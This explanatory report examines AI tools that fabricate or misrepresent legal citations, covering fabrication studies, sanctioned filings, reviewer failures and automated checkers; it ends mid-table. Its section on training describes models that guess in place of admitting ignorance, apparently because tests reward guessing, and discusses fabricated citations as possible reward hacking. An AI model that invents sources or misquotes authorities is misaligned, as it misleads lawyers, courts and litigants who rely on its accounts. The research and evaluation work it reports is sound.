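A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns from its training data. The format of a legal citation is easy to learn because millions of citations follow it. The numbers are much harder, because nothing about the name *Brown v. Board of Education* implies volume 347 or page 483. The model must have memorised them, which is likely for a famous case and unlikely for one that hardly anyone cites. If it hasn't, it can still produce a name, a volume and a page that look right.

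The content of a case is even harder for a model to get right. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models get the titles of papers right more often than the details because titles appear all over the internet, while the details usually appear only in the full text. The same is probably true of court decisions, since many briefs repeat a case's name and a sentence about it, but few reproduce the paragraph that limits the holding.

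This explains why the model doesn't know the answer, but it could still say so. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that standard training and tests reward guessing, an argument that Naboulsi (2026) summarises in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*. Suppose that a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and takes away *c* points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect this score from a guess:

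p − c(1 − p)

Most tests set *c*, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing is worthwhile only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. A lawyer citing cases to a judge is in a situation much more like the test with the nine-point penalty, but the developers of the lawyer's tool may have optimised it for tests with no penalty.

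Fan and colleagues also asked models short questions about obscure artworks and research papers, some real and some invented. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and tended to guess when it was real. Fan and colleagues suspect a real but obscure item leaves a trace in the training data, which gives a guess some chance of being right. If the same is true of law, lawyers should worry most about little-known areas where real cases exist.

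### Does training encourage fabrication?

Developers train a base model to predict text, then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people or software rate highly. Naboulsi wanted to know whether post-training teaches models to fabricate citations, since a rater who likes to see sources but doesn't check them will reward a fake one as much as a real one.

Naboulsi published the predictions and the analysis plan before running any model. The study used 12 publicly downloadable models from three families, each at four stages of training. The models answered 900 questions about American federal case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions concerned well-known sources, a third real but obscure ones, and a third had no genuine source.

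Changing only the prompt produced the clearest result. Asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74% in post-trained models. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources produced a share of about 45%, so length accounts for only part of the increase. In base models, asking for citations lowered the share from 9% to under 1% because they mostly stopped citing anything. A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, instead fabricated more when asked for citations.

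This is bad news for legal drafting, because a request for legal research is nearly always a request for citations. But it does not show that rewards cause fabrication. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on the obscure real sources. Post-training increased fabrication a great deal on all three kinds of question, but the predicted pattern did not appear in the 12 models or after Naboulsi added three more. Most of the increase had also appeared by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward for its own. Naboulsi accepts that the models may simply have been following an instruction to cite sources they could not check.

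The percentages are rough. Another language model judged most of the citations, and in a hand-checked sample, about a fifth of those it labeled fabricated were not fabricated. The models tested were also much smaller than the best ones lawyers can now use, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

### What a legal database fixes

Legal research products use retrieval to try to prevent invented citations. The software searches a collection of real cases and puts the most relevant passages into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. A model that copies its citations from the search results is less likely to invent one. It can still choose an irrelevant case, alter a quotation or overstate what a judge decided, because it has to write the answer in its own words.

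In an early study, Varun Magesh and colleagues reported in 2025 that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Demir notes that companies had marketed some of these tools as free of hallucinations. The tools tested are now old. The figure also includes wrong statements of law and real sources that did not support the answer, so it does not mean that up to a third of the answers contained an invented case.

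Fan and colleagues measured the two problems separately for questions about scientific research, with and without web search. They counted a source as false if it did not exist or had the wrong details, and then checked whether the source supported the claim:

| Model | False source, without → with search | Unsupported claim, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning on) | 28% → 6% | 74% → 52% |
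| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% → 7% | 84% → 30% |

Search removed most of the false sources, but many claims still went beyond what the sources contained. For legal questions, Fan and colleagues report only a single rate that combines both errors. With search, that rate fell from 45% to 33% for Claude and barely changed for GPT-5.2 (34% to 36%). Newer models have replaced both. A commercial legal database such as Westlaw may also work better than web search because it contains the full text of court decisions. Some of the unsupported claims about research came from papers that the models could find but not open.

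### The Princeton drafting experiment

Most of these studies test models with questions, but the sanction record consists of documents. Liu and colleagues came closer to what happens in a law office by collecting real filings with AI-generated errors, working out prompts that could have produced them, and giving the same 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models released between 2023 and 2025. One prompt described a plaintiff's finances and asked for an objection, with relevant cases cited, to a judge's recommendation against waiving a court fee.

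The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match its number. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model from mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

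Newer models also put more citations in each document, and each one adds to the risk for whoever signs it. If each citation is independently false with the same probability, a ten-citation brief has about a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation at the 1.23% rate, and a 49% chance at the 6.57% rate. The real chances may be lower because errors probably cluster in some documents. The citations also became harder to recognise. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had themselves been cited more than 500 times, while for one of the GPT-4o models the median was 105.

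These rates omit misquotations, wrong pages and misrepresented content, so the full error rates must be higher. But the prompts came from filings in which AI had already failed, so they may be harder than an average request. All eight models were the defaults for free ChatGPT users, so the experiment is a good guide to what a pro se litigant would have received in 2025, but a poor guide to what a large law firm can buy now.

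At least for fabricated citations, the 2026 evidence casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the problem will not correct itself as models improve.

### Models released in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Princeton experiment with models from 2026. The closest evidence is from Thailand. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 33 models 500 questions based on real court decisions and checked whether each statute section cited in the answers existed. In one version, the models answered from memory, without a search tool.

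The best models almost never invented a section. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and all of them existed, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent attempts, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 0.05% for Fable 5.1. Even that upper limit is less than a hundredth of the rate for GPT-5.1 in the Princeton experiment, though the tasks were very different.

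Some small open models often invented the sections they cited. The rate was 53% for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and still 11% for a version of another model with extra legal training. When models had a search tool, the rate depended mostly on whether they used it. Several never did, including one trained on Thai legal text. A product that advertises access to a legal database can therefore still answer without searching it.

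The best models were also much better at citing sections that exist than at citing the ones the court had relied on. They would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that checked only whether the cited sections exist. Overlap with the court's citations was scored from 0 to 1, with the score falling when a model missed a section the court used or added one it did not. Even with search, the commercial models scored only 0.46 to 0.66. The extra sections were often related law and not necessarily mistakes.

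The same models may not do equally well with American cases. Statutes are a much smaller body of text than case law, and a model could plausibly memorise the section numbers of a country's main codes but not the volume and page of every district court decision. The Thai questions also did not involve writing a one-sided brief.

### When there is nothing to cite

Sometimes no authority supports the client's argument, and the right response is to say so. Demir tested models on a similar task. Each question showed a passage from an American court opinion that cited a case, and the model had to choose which of five short summaries of holdings belonged there. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the correct answer.

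The six generative models still picked a holding in many of those questions, from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did best, to 86% for GPT-4o-mini, an older model. Claude Haiku 5.5 picked one in 81%. All six chose the same wrong holding in one question about a court's power to provide a remedy.

Demir used inexpensive models at low reasoning settings, and multiple choice is an unusual way to do legal research. Listing the holdings may lead a model to guess when it would not if writing freely. But the results fit the argument about guessing, and a lawyer's request for support for a weak argument can similarly push a model to produce an answer.

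The prompt can reduce that pressure. In Naboulsi's study, 68% of answers to a plain question contained a citation. When the prompt added that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, this fell to 32%. The instruction presumably also prevented some correct citations.

### Three cases

Court cases show which tasks people give these tools. In the three cases below, lawyers used AI to format a reference, draft a brief and describe a trial. The codes follow the scheme for filings and are an interpretation of the public accounts.

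| Field | *Concord v. Anthropic* | *United States v. Farris* | New Mexico murder appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Format a reference | Draft appeal briefs from court documents | Unknown, but the output described a trial |
| False content | Wrong title and authors for a real article | Three false quotations, two misrepresented authorities | Invented witnesses, invented testimony by a real witness |
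| Entered at | Editing | Drafting | Probably drafting |
| Model error | Known | Known | Known |
| Severity | G | F (potential) | At least D |

In *Concord*, music publishers sued Anthropic over its use of song lyrics to train Claude. An Anthropic data scientist gave written evidence that cited an article in a statistics journal. The article was real, and the company's lawyers had found it with an ordinary search. One of them gave Claude the link and asked for a formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. In 2025 the judge struck out the part of the evidence that relied on the article, which is why the case is marked G.

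This error is closest to a mismatched name in the five-part taxonomy. The lawyer already had the source and asked the tool only to fix the reference's punctuation and order, so a test that asks chatbots to find cases would never reveal the error. An office can't safely limit its checks to references that came from AI research, because a tool can also damage a good reference later.

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* involved a product built for lawyers. The defendant was appealing his prison sentence, and his court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel and generate first drafts of the briefs, according to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*. The court became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skills Results", according to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'*.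 In *Farris*, the lawyer concedes that AI produced three quotations that appear in no legal authority, and that his briefs misrepresented two holdings.

The cases he cited were real, as Lawyers Mutual of Kentucky's *Sixth Circuit Signals Zero Tolerance for AI Hallucinations in Appellate Practice* points out. This fits the idea that retrieval prevents invented cases but not misquotation or misrepresentation, though one case can't establish it. The public accounts don't show whether CoCounsel retrieved the full opinions and misquoted them, retrieved only summaries and filled in the rest, or didn't search at all for those sentences. An engineer would most want to know this, because these failures have different remedies. The severity grade is F because the court removed the lawyer without deciding the appeal, so a new lawyer presumably had to argue it again.

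In the New Mexico case, a lawyer appealing a murder conviction filed a brief that referred to nonexistent witnesses and attributed invented testimony to a real one, according to Internet For Lawyers. The state's Supreme Court held the lawyer in contempt, News From The States reports. Invented witnesses resemble fabricated citations, and invented testimony resembles false quotations, but finding them requires comparing the brief with the trial transcript rather than searching a legal database. The coding scheme should therefore have another entry under false content for invented facts about the case itself.

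It is unclear whether the lawyer gave the tool the transcript. If he did, the tool distorted a document it had been given. If he didn't, the tool made up the missing content when it should have pointed out the gap, and the remedy might be as simple as having it refuse to summarise a trial without the record.

### What to measure

A test of a legal AI tool should report a separate rate for each type of error. Suppose that 5% of the citations from each of two tools are false. The first tool invents 4% and misrepresents 1%, while the second invents none and misrepresents 5%. After someone looks up every citation and removes the invented ones, about 1% of the first tool's citations are still false, compared with 5% of the second's. The tools have the same overall error rate, but the second is much riskier for an office that only does lookups.

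The tasks should also resemble the ones that go wrong. For drafting, the Princeton prompts are a good start, but someone would have to read the cases as well as look them up. Editing is much easier to test because the evaluator already knows the right answer. The evaluator could take a few hundred verified references from old briefs, ask the tool to format them or shorten the paragraphs around them, and use ordinary software to compare every name, number and quotation with the original. This would catch the *Concord* error without any legal expertise. To test trial summaries, the evaluator could compare the witnesses in the summary with those in the transcript, then repeat the test with part of the transcript missing.

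Realistic prompts are messier than most test questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers often leave out facts, use everyday words for legal concepts and start from mistaken ideas about the law, which a model may accept and build on. This argument is plausible but is not based on a measured effect. An evaluator could test it by writing each request twice, as a lawyer would and as a worried tenant might. Test conversations should also last more than one turn, because Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation.

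Evaluators should test the product as people use it, with its search tool and normal settings, and log what it searches for and retrieves. They could then tell whether an error like the one in *Farris* came from the search or from the writing.

Finally, some of the tasks should ask for an authority that doesn't exist. These are hard to construct because the evaluator has to be confident that there is none. For the questions without a genuine source, Naboulsi searched several databases and rejected any invented title that came close to a real one. A legal version might ask for a case that adopts a rule every court has so far rejected. A tool would get full marks for reporting that it found none, and perhaps extra credit for offering the nearest real case and explaining how it differs.

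The results need to show both how often the tool cites something when nothing fits and how often it cites nothing when a good authority exists. Qwen3-8B, a small model in Demir's study, picked a wrong holding in only 22% of the questions without a right one, a lower rate than any of the six generative models in the main comparison. But it also answered "none" in 58% of the questions that did have a right one, so its low error rate on the first group came mostly from answering "none" often. A lawyer would soon stop using a tool like that, or learn to ignore it when it reported finding nothing.

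## Review failures: what people did not check or did not catch

A tool that invents one case in ten does little damage if somebody opens every case before the brief goes to court. When a false citation does get through, the person who was supposed to check it has failed in one of three ways:

- In a *skipped check*, the reviewer never compared the citation with its source.
- In a *weak check*, the reviewer did something that could not have found the error, such as reading the draft for style.
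- In a *missed error*, the reviewer made a check that could have found the error, but overlooked it or dismissed the warning signs.

A judge has little reason to separate these three review failures, because whoever signed the filing is responsible for all of them. But they need different remedies. A better database won't help a partner who never opens the cited cases. A partner who reads only for style could read the draft five times and still miss an invented case. Someone who opened the right page but missed a changed word might need a second reader, or software that shows the two texts side by side.

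Whether a check is adequate depends on the error. A database lookup is enough to catch most invented cases, but not false quotations. *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations*, a 2026 Bloomberg Law article, describes polished filings that cite real cases but show no sign that a lawyer thought about how they apply. Even checking every quotation might miss this problem.

### What the reviewers did

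The codes in this section are an interpretation of the court orders and of the lawyers' own accounts.

APTA's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025) reproduces *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal over unpaid wages and commissions. Sylvia Noland's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, drafted the appeal briefs himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. He filed the enhanced versions without reading them. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were false, although most of the cases were real. One case supposedly condemned "frivolous litigation tactics", but a search of the decision would have shown that neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in it.

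Mostafavi admitted that he skipped his own check. The AI platforms were probably a weak check too, but this is less certain because the court did not describe what he asked them to do or whether they could search a legal database. Mixon (2025), in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, concludes that "AI cannot verify AI" and that the platforms amplified each other's fabrications. Mixon is a managing attorney at the court that decided the case but wrote in a personal capacity, and these conclusions go further than the court's opinion. An AI tool can compare a quotation with the cited decision if it can open the decision, but if it sees only the brief, it can judge little more than whether the quotation sounds right.

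The other side's lawyers answered Noland's arguments and apparently learned of the false quotations only from the court's show-cause order. This was one reason the court awarded them none of the $10,000 it fined Mostafavi. In the coding scheme, their failure to notice is a missed chance at interception rather than a review failure, because they had not signed the brief and were not responsible for checking it. Barago (2026) argues in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* that lawyers can no longer assume an opponent's authorities exist. This is good advice, but an office would be unwise to rely on its opponents following it.

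Sometimes the opposing party catches the errors. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a government lawyer used generative AI for a brief that contained false quotations and misstated holdings. FindLaw reports that Derence Fivehouse, who was representing himself against the department, found the errors by looking up the cited authorities.

*Nora v. M & A Transport, Inc* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, shows how easily a coder can choose the wrong category. The defendants pointed out three suspicious citations in a motion signed by the plaintiff's lawyer, Laci Hamilton. She replied that she had "mistakenly verified" them with Westlaw Precision, an AI-assisted research product. The judge asked for her research history, and the three citations were not in it. A colleague had emailed them to her. Under oath, Hamilton agreed that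 Westlaw had not generated them. She had assumed it had because she did all her research there, and she had not checked her history before telling the court that Westlaw was the source.

This was a skipped check, and the false statement that followed belongs under conduct after discovery. But 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* presents her as blaming Westlaw. It mentions that another lawyer, since suspended, produced the citations, but leaves out her admission that Westlaw did not generate them. A researcher who relied on the article might attribute the failure to a weak check and test Westlaw Precision for a fault it may not have. Nobody has established which tool her colleague used.

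The three citations also needed different checks. One citation's number belonged to another case, and another cited a case that did not exist, so a lookup would have exposed both errors. The third cited a real case that had nothing to do with moving a lawsuit to another court, the subject of the motion, so someone would have had to read the case to catch the error.

The truth came out in *Nora* only because the judge kept asking how the lawyer had checked her work. According to the law firm Reminger, the Sixth Circuit has ruled that such questions do not breach lawyer-client confidentiality, and the firm expects the ruling to encourage courts to ask them.

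In *United States of America v. Czartorski* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, three state troopers faced charges of using unreasonable force. One of them, whose lawyer had given ChatGPT a list of cases, asked for separate trials on the counts against him. Another defendant had already questioned one of the three fabricated citations in the lawyer's motion, because its Westlaw number led nowhere and its quotation was not in Lexis.

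The lawyer said he found the cases himself before using ChatGPT. Even if he did, ChatGPT could still misstate them, and he apparently did not compare its answer with the decisions, so the likely code is a skipped check. The judge quoted another court's warning that lawyers and judges who recognise a case may assume that the quotation or holding is accurate. That seems especially likely if they have just chosen the case themselves.

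404 Media describes a lawyer in Washington, D.C., who put his quotations and cases into a brief and then edited it with ProWritingAid, a writing tool. He said he had not known that quotations had been added. He also had not double-checked the citations from his research tool, but a check before the edit would not have covered later changes, so the last check has to come after the last AI edit.

*Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (D. Kan. 2026) is an example of a weak check. David Cooper, the local lawyer in this patent case, received two AI-assisted drafts on the day they were due. He read both in full but looked up none of the quotations or citations because none drew his attention.

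Reading for anything that looks odd works poorly if the errors look normal, and knowing the law may sometimes make them look more normal. One false quotation came from an invented case, but the case's docket number was real and belonged to a Social Security appeal that the same judge had handled. Another used real words from the Supreme Court's leading decision on expert evidence but attributed them to the wrong case. Those words are good law, and an experienced trial lawyer might well recognise them as such.

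A clear example of a missed error is much harder to find. The best candidate is a Michigan brief in 404 Media's collection. The lawyers said they normally combined AI research with "strict verification and compliance checks". On the night of the deadline, they were assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits when their internet connection failed, and they missed incorrect text that AI had put in parentheses after five cases. But only their own account describes the check, and it doesn't establish how much of the checking they did that night.

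| Case | Reviewer | What the reviewer did | Failure | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Noland* | Signing lawyer | Did not read the final briefs | Skipped check | Known |
| *Noland* | Other AI platforms | Looked for errors | Weak check | Potential |
| *Nora* | Signing lawyer | Did not verify the three citations | Skipped check | Known |
| *Czartorski* | Lawyer who used ChatGPT | Apparently did not compare its answer with the cases | Skipped check | Potential |
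| *Lexos* | Local lawyer | Read the drafts but looked up nothing | Weak check | Known |
| Michigan brief | Lawyers who filed it | Said that their usual check went wrong | Missed error | Potential |

These cases were chosen for their detail, so the table does not show how common each failure is. Errors that a lawyer checked for but missed may really be rare, since looking up the cited case makes most false citations fairly obvious. But they would also be hard to recognise in a court order, because the brief looks the same whether the lawyer checked badly or not at all.

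### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Mixon thinks it combines with confirmation bias, the preference for information that supports what we already want to believe. A chatbot's citation looks like the product of research, and the lawyer is already hoping for a case that supports the argument.

Automation bias could lead to any of the three failures. A lawyer who trusts the tool may skip the check, choose an easy one, or explain away a bad result, as Schwartz may have done in *Mata* when he could not find a case that ChatGPT had supplied. But a court order rarely proves that automation bias was the cause. Cooper relied on two colleagues, and LoDuca relied on Schwartz. A lawyer with an hour left before a deadline may also skip the check for lack of time, even if they distrust the chatbot.

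Experiments are better evidence because researchers control which suggestions are wrong. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time, respectively. Experience helped, but not enough for a law firm to assume that a senior partner will notice what a junior associate missed.

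Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in 2025 that is closer to ordinary chatbot use. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to judge its answers critically. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other half. The trial was small, but it suggests that teaching people about AI mistakes doesn't stop them from accepting some.

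People can abandon correct answers when a machine disagrees with them. Scientific American describes an experiment inspired by drone warfare, in which participants labelled images as civilians or enemy combatants and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave random feedback on each label. The participants' first answers were mostly right, but they changed them in most cases where the robot disagreed. In another experiment, at the Wharton School, feedback on each answer and cash for correct ones both reduced reliance on faulty AI, but neither eliminated it.

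Warnings about AI errors seem to have a limited effect on whether people check its work. Researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths, then had them use it for both tasks. Students who received the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to verify ChatGPT's work on that task. The warning had no significant effect on the maths problems, and few students checked those answers. Some said they already trusted AI with maths, and some said the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines, left them less time to check.

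By analogy, a memo warning lawyers about invented cases might make them more likely to look up case names but no more likely to check quotations. Nobody seems to have tested this. Being caught doesn't always stop lawyers from citing invented cases again. Scientific American mentions an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented precedent, promised not to do it again, and cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

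None of these experiments tested lawyers checking briefs. A radiologist who doubts the AI's suggestion still has to interpret an ambiguous image, but a lawyer can often resolve a doubt by opening the case. Lawyers who do so might therefore do much better than the radiologists did.

### When a second person checks

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two work independently. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of false citations. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. If the second reviewer simply trusts the first, the office still misses 20%.

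Hospitals have long used double checks for medicines. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at an Australian children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. The nurses nearly always did one, but it was independent for only 36 doses, or 1%. For another 93%, the check was what the researchers call "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she had just worked out.

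When the rules required a double check, doses that got one were not significantly less likely to involve an error than doses that got an incomplete check or none. When a double check was optional, the odds of an error were about 29% lower if nurses did one. Nurses may have paid more attention when they chose to check, or those who chose to check may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. The study can't separate these explanations, and it included too few independent checks to show whether they work.

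The Boston hospital study from the 1990s offers more support for having someone else check the work. About half of all ordering errors went uncaught, but nurses caught most of the rest. The nurses had not written the orders, and they had reason to read them closely because they were about to give the drugs.

An associate who hands a partner a draft and says "I've checked the cites" primes the partner's check. The office could make the check independent by giving the partner the draft without that assurance and having the partner open the cases separately. Asking one chatbot to check another raises the same problem, since the second adds little if it tends to make the same mistakes. In Demir's multiple-choice test, all six generative models chose the same wrong holding on one question.

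### Does checking use up the time saved?

Lawyers use AI largely to save time, and checking its work can use up most of the time saved, depending on the check. Suppose AI saves six hours of research and drafting on a brief with 20 citations. Looking up each case and searching it for the quoted words might take two minutes, or 40 minutes for all 20. Reading enough of each case to judge whether it supports the argument might take another 15 minutes, or five hours for all 20. Most of the saving remains after the first check, but only 20 minutes of it remain after both.

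But a lawyer who did the research without AI would also have had to spend those five hours reading the cases. When a tool appears to save that time, the lawyer has skipped a required part of the job. The *Noland* court wrote that the responsible lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, whatever its source.

The objection still has some force. A lawyer who finds a case through research learns why it matters while finding it, but someone checking an AI draft has to work that out afterwards, which could take longer. AI can also supply more authorities than a person would have bothered to find, and the newer models in the Princeton drafting experiment cited more cases per document. One solution is to cite fewer cases, since a brief is probably better with eight cases that somebody has read than with 20 unread ones.

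Checking only a sample of citations saves less work than it seems to. If two of a filing's 20 citations are false and a lawyer checks five at random, the chance of finding at least one false citation is only about 45%. To raise that chance above 90%, the lawyer would have to check 14, and might as well check all 20.

Checking only the first few pages may be worse. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that a run of correct analysis can lead a lawyer to relax just before the first fabrication. In their worked example, six correct pieces of legal analysis come before an invented case. The example is calculated from a drastically simplified model with numbers they chose, so it is not evidence of where errors occur in real briefs. Their practical advice is still sound, because reading only the opening tells a lawyer nothing about the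 citations on page 20.

An office can also make each check quicker. After his law clerk filed AI-generated material, a Texas lawyer in 404 Media's collection began to require a printout of every cited case with the relevant passage marked. The person who drafted the argument should already know where the passage is, so marking it takes little extra time, and a missing printout is hard to overlook. But the marking also primes the reviewer, and a partner who reads only the marked passage could miss the next paragraph, where the court limits the rule.

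### How to test reviewers

An evaluator can measure review by planting known errors in practice drafts and recording what reviewers do. The drafts should start from real briefs whose citations have already been verified. The evaluator then adds a few invented cases, false quotations and misrepresented authorities, preferably copied from mistakes AI tools have made. The misattributed quotation in *Lexos* would be a good example, because a reader who knows the law well could still miss it.

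The results need a separate detection rate for each type of error. Suppose that ten lawyers each review a draft with two errors of each type, with these invented results:

| Planted error | Sources opened | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Looked up 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| False quotation | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Misrepresented authority | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 (20%) |

The overall detection rate is 31 of 60, or 52%, but it varies greatly by type of error. The lawyers are good at finding invented cases. They miss most of the false quotations because they don't open the source, so a rule requiring them to open it would probably help. They open half of the misrepresented authorities but usually don't see the problem, so a rule about opening sources would not be enough for those.

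With only ten lawyers, the percentages are rough. If the 20 chances to catch an invented case were independent, 18 catches would be consistent with a true rate from about 68% to 99%. The uncertainty is larger than that because one careless lawyer can miss both invented cases in a draft.

The share of sources opened helps separate the three kinds of failure, which is often impossible from court orders. The check was skipped if the reviewer never looked up the source of a planted error, and weak if the reviewer only confirmed that a misquoted case exists. If the reviewer had the relevant page open and still approved the citation, the reviewer missed the error. Reviewers may open a page without reading it, so the evaluator should also ask a few of them to explain their decisions afterwards.

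The evaluator should record the time each review takes and include some drafts with no planted errors. Otherwise a reviewer who marks every citation as suspicious would get a perfect score and create hours of extra work for colleagues. Reviewers will also look harder if they know a draft contains errors, so the firm could tell its lawyers that practice drafts will occasionally appear among their normal work, without saying which ones, and make sure that no practice draft can reach a court.

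The same test can compare remedies. The evaluator could randomly assign reviewers either an afternoon or half an hour, and warn half of each group about invented cases. If the warned lawyers looked up more case names but caught no more false quotations, the Boston University result would apply to law too, and the firm would know that its memo also had to mention quotations.

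## Checking citations by machine

Software could do many of the checks that lawyers skip. An office could run every draft through a checker before anyone signs it, and a court could do the same with every filing it receives. Whether this would help depends on which errors the checker finds and how many good citations it flags by mistake.

### How a checker works

A checker that covers all the common types of false citation has to do five things:

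1. Extract each citation from the draft, with the case name, any quotation and the claim that the citation is there to support.
2. Look up the volume and page number in a database of cases.
3. Compare the name of the case in the database with the name in the draft.
4. Search the decision for the quoted words.
5. Judge whether the decision, and the cited page in particular, supports the claim.

As Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, steps 2 and 3 are database lookups, while steps 4 and 5 require access to the opinion. Finding a quotation is mostly a text search, though the software has to tolerate brackets, ellipses and scanning errors. A language model is most useful in step 5, the only step that needs something like legal reading. Developers often use one for step 1 as well, and if it misses a citation, no later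 step will check that citation.

A citation can pass all five steps and still be unusable because a later court overturned the decision. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case. Citators still require paid subscriptions, according to Hicks, although Free Law Project is building a free one.

Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes Mellea-LRC, an open-source checker that extracts case citations and checks whether they are authentic and support the text. Its developers tried it on 26 real court filings with false citations, and it can process a document in about eight minutes. The announcement doesn't include how many of the false citations the tool found or how many genuine ones it flagged.

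### The Princeton benchmark

Liu and colleagues measured both for several models, in the same study as their drafting experiment. Their benchmark, LePhantomCite, contains 1,300 short excerpts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them false. A thousand come from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. The researchers put errors into half of these, for example by swapping case names, changing page numbers or replacing a word or two of a quotation with synonyms. The other 300 excerpts are statements by language models about what a case decided, which the researchers checked by hand.

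They ran five models as agents that could look up citations, search the web and read opinions, with a limit of 30 steps per excerpt. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8. The results are for 390 excerpts set aside for testing.

*Recall* is the share of the false passages that the checker flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. *F1* combines the two, and is high only if both are:

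F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5 had the highest recall, 84.4%, but its F1 was only 55.0%. Solving the formula for precision shows why:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = (0.550 × 0.844) / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

About six in ten of its flags were therefore false alarms. Claude Code missed more errors but raised far fewer false alarms:

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
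|---|---|---|
| Recall: non-existent citation | 100% | 94% |
| Recall: mismatched name | 100% | 84% |
| Recall: wrong page | 53% | 4% |
| Recall: misquotation | 95% | 72% |
| Recall: misrepresented content | 83% | 66% |
| Recall: all types | 84% | 63% |
| Precision | 41% | 76% |
| F1 | 55% | 69% |

GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt and reached the step limit in 29.5% of excerpts, often after repeating searches that had already failed. Liu and colleagues attribute many of its misses to running out of steps or stopping before checking every citation. In a human reviewer, these would be skipped checks. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, was more like a reviewer who makes a weak check. It spent nearly half of its steps looking up citations and 15% searching opinions, while GPT-5 spent 25% and 37%. Qwen3-8B found only 31% of the misquotations.

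### Precision in a real draft

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are false, which is far more than in most drafts. In the Princeton drafting experiment, the rate for GPT-5.1 was under 7%, not counting misquotations and misrepresentations. A checker's precision falls when false citations are rarer, because there are fewer of them to find and more genuine ones to flag by mistake.

To estimate how far it falls, we first need the number of false alarms per genuine citation. The estimate below is rough because the published scores count flagged passages, and a checker can flag a citation and its quotation separately. We assume one flag per citation and the same mix of citations in the test excerpts as in the whole benchmark.

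A recall of 84.4% on 1,107 false citations means about 934 correct flags. If these are 40.8% of all flags, there are about 2,290 flags, and about 1,356 of them are false alarms. There are 3,392 genuine citations, so that is 0.40 false alarms per genuine citation. The same calculation for Claude Code gives 0.064.

Now take 1,000 citations from real drafts, of which 2% are false. The GPT-5 agent would catch about 17 of the 20 false ones (0.844 × 20) and raise about 392 false alarms (0.40 × 980). Its precision would be 17 / 409, or about 4%. These are the results for three rates of false citations:

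| Share of citations that are false | GPT-5: correct flags / false alarms | GPT-5: precision | Claude Code: correct flags / false alarms | Claude Code: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (benchmark) | 208 / 301 | 41% | 155 / 49 | 76% |
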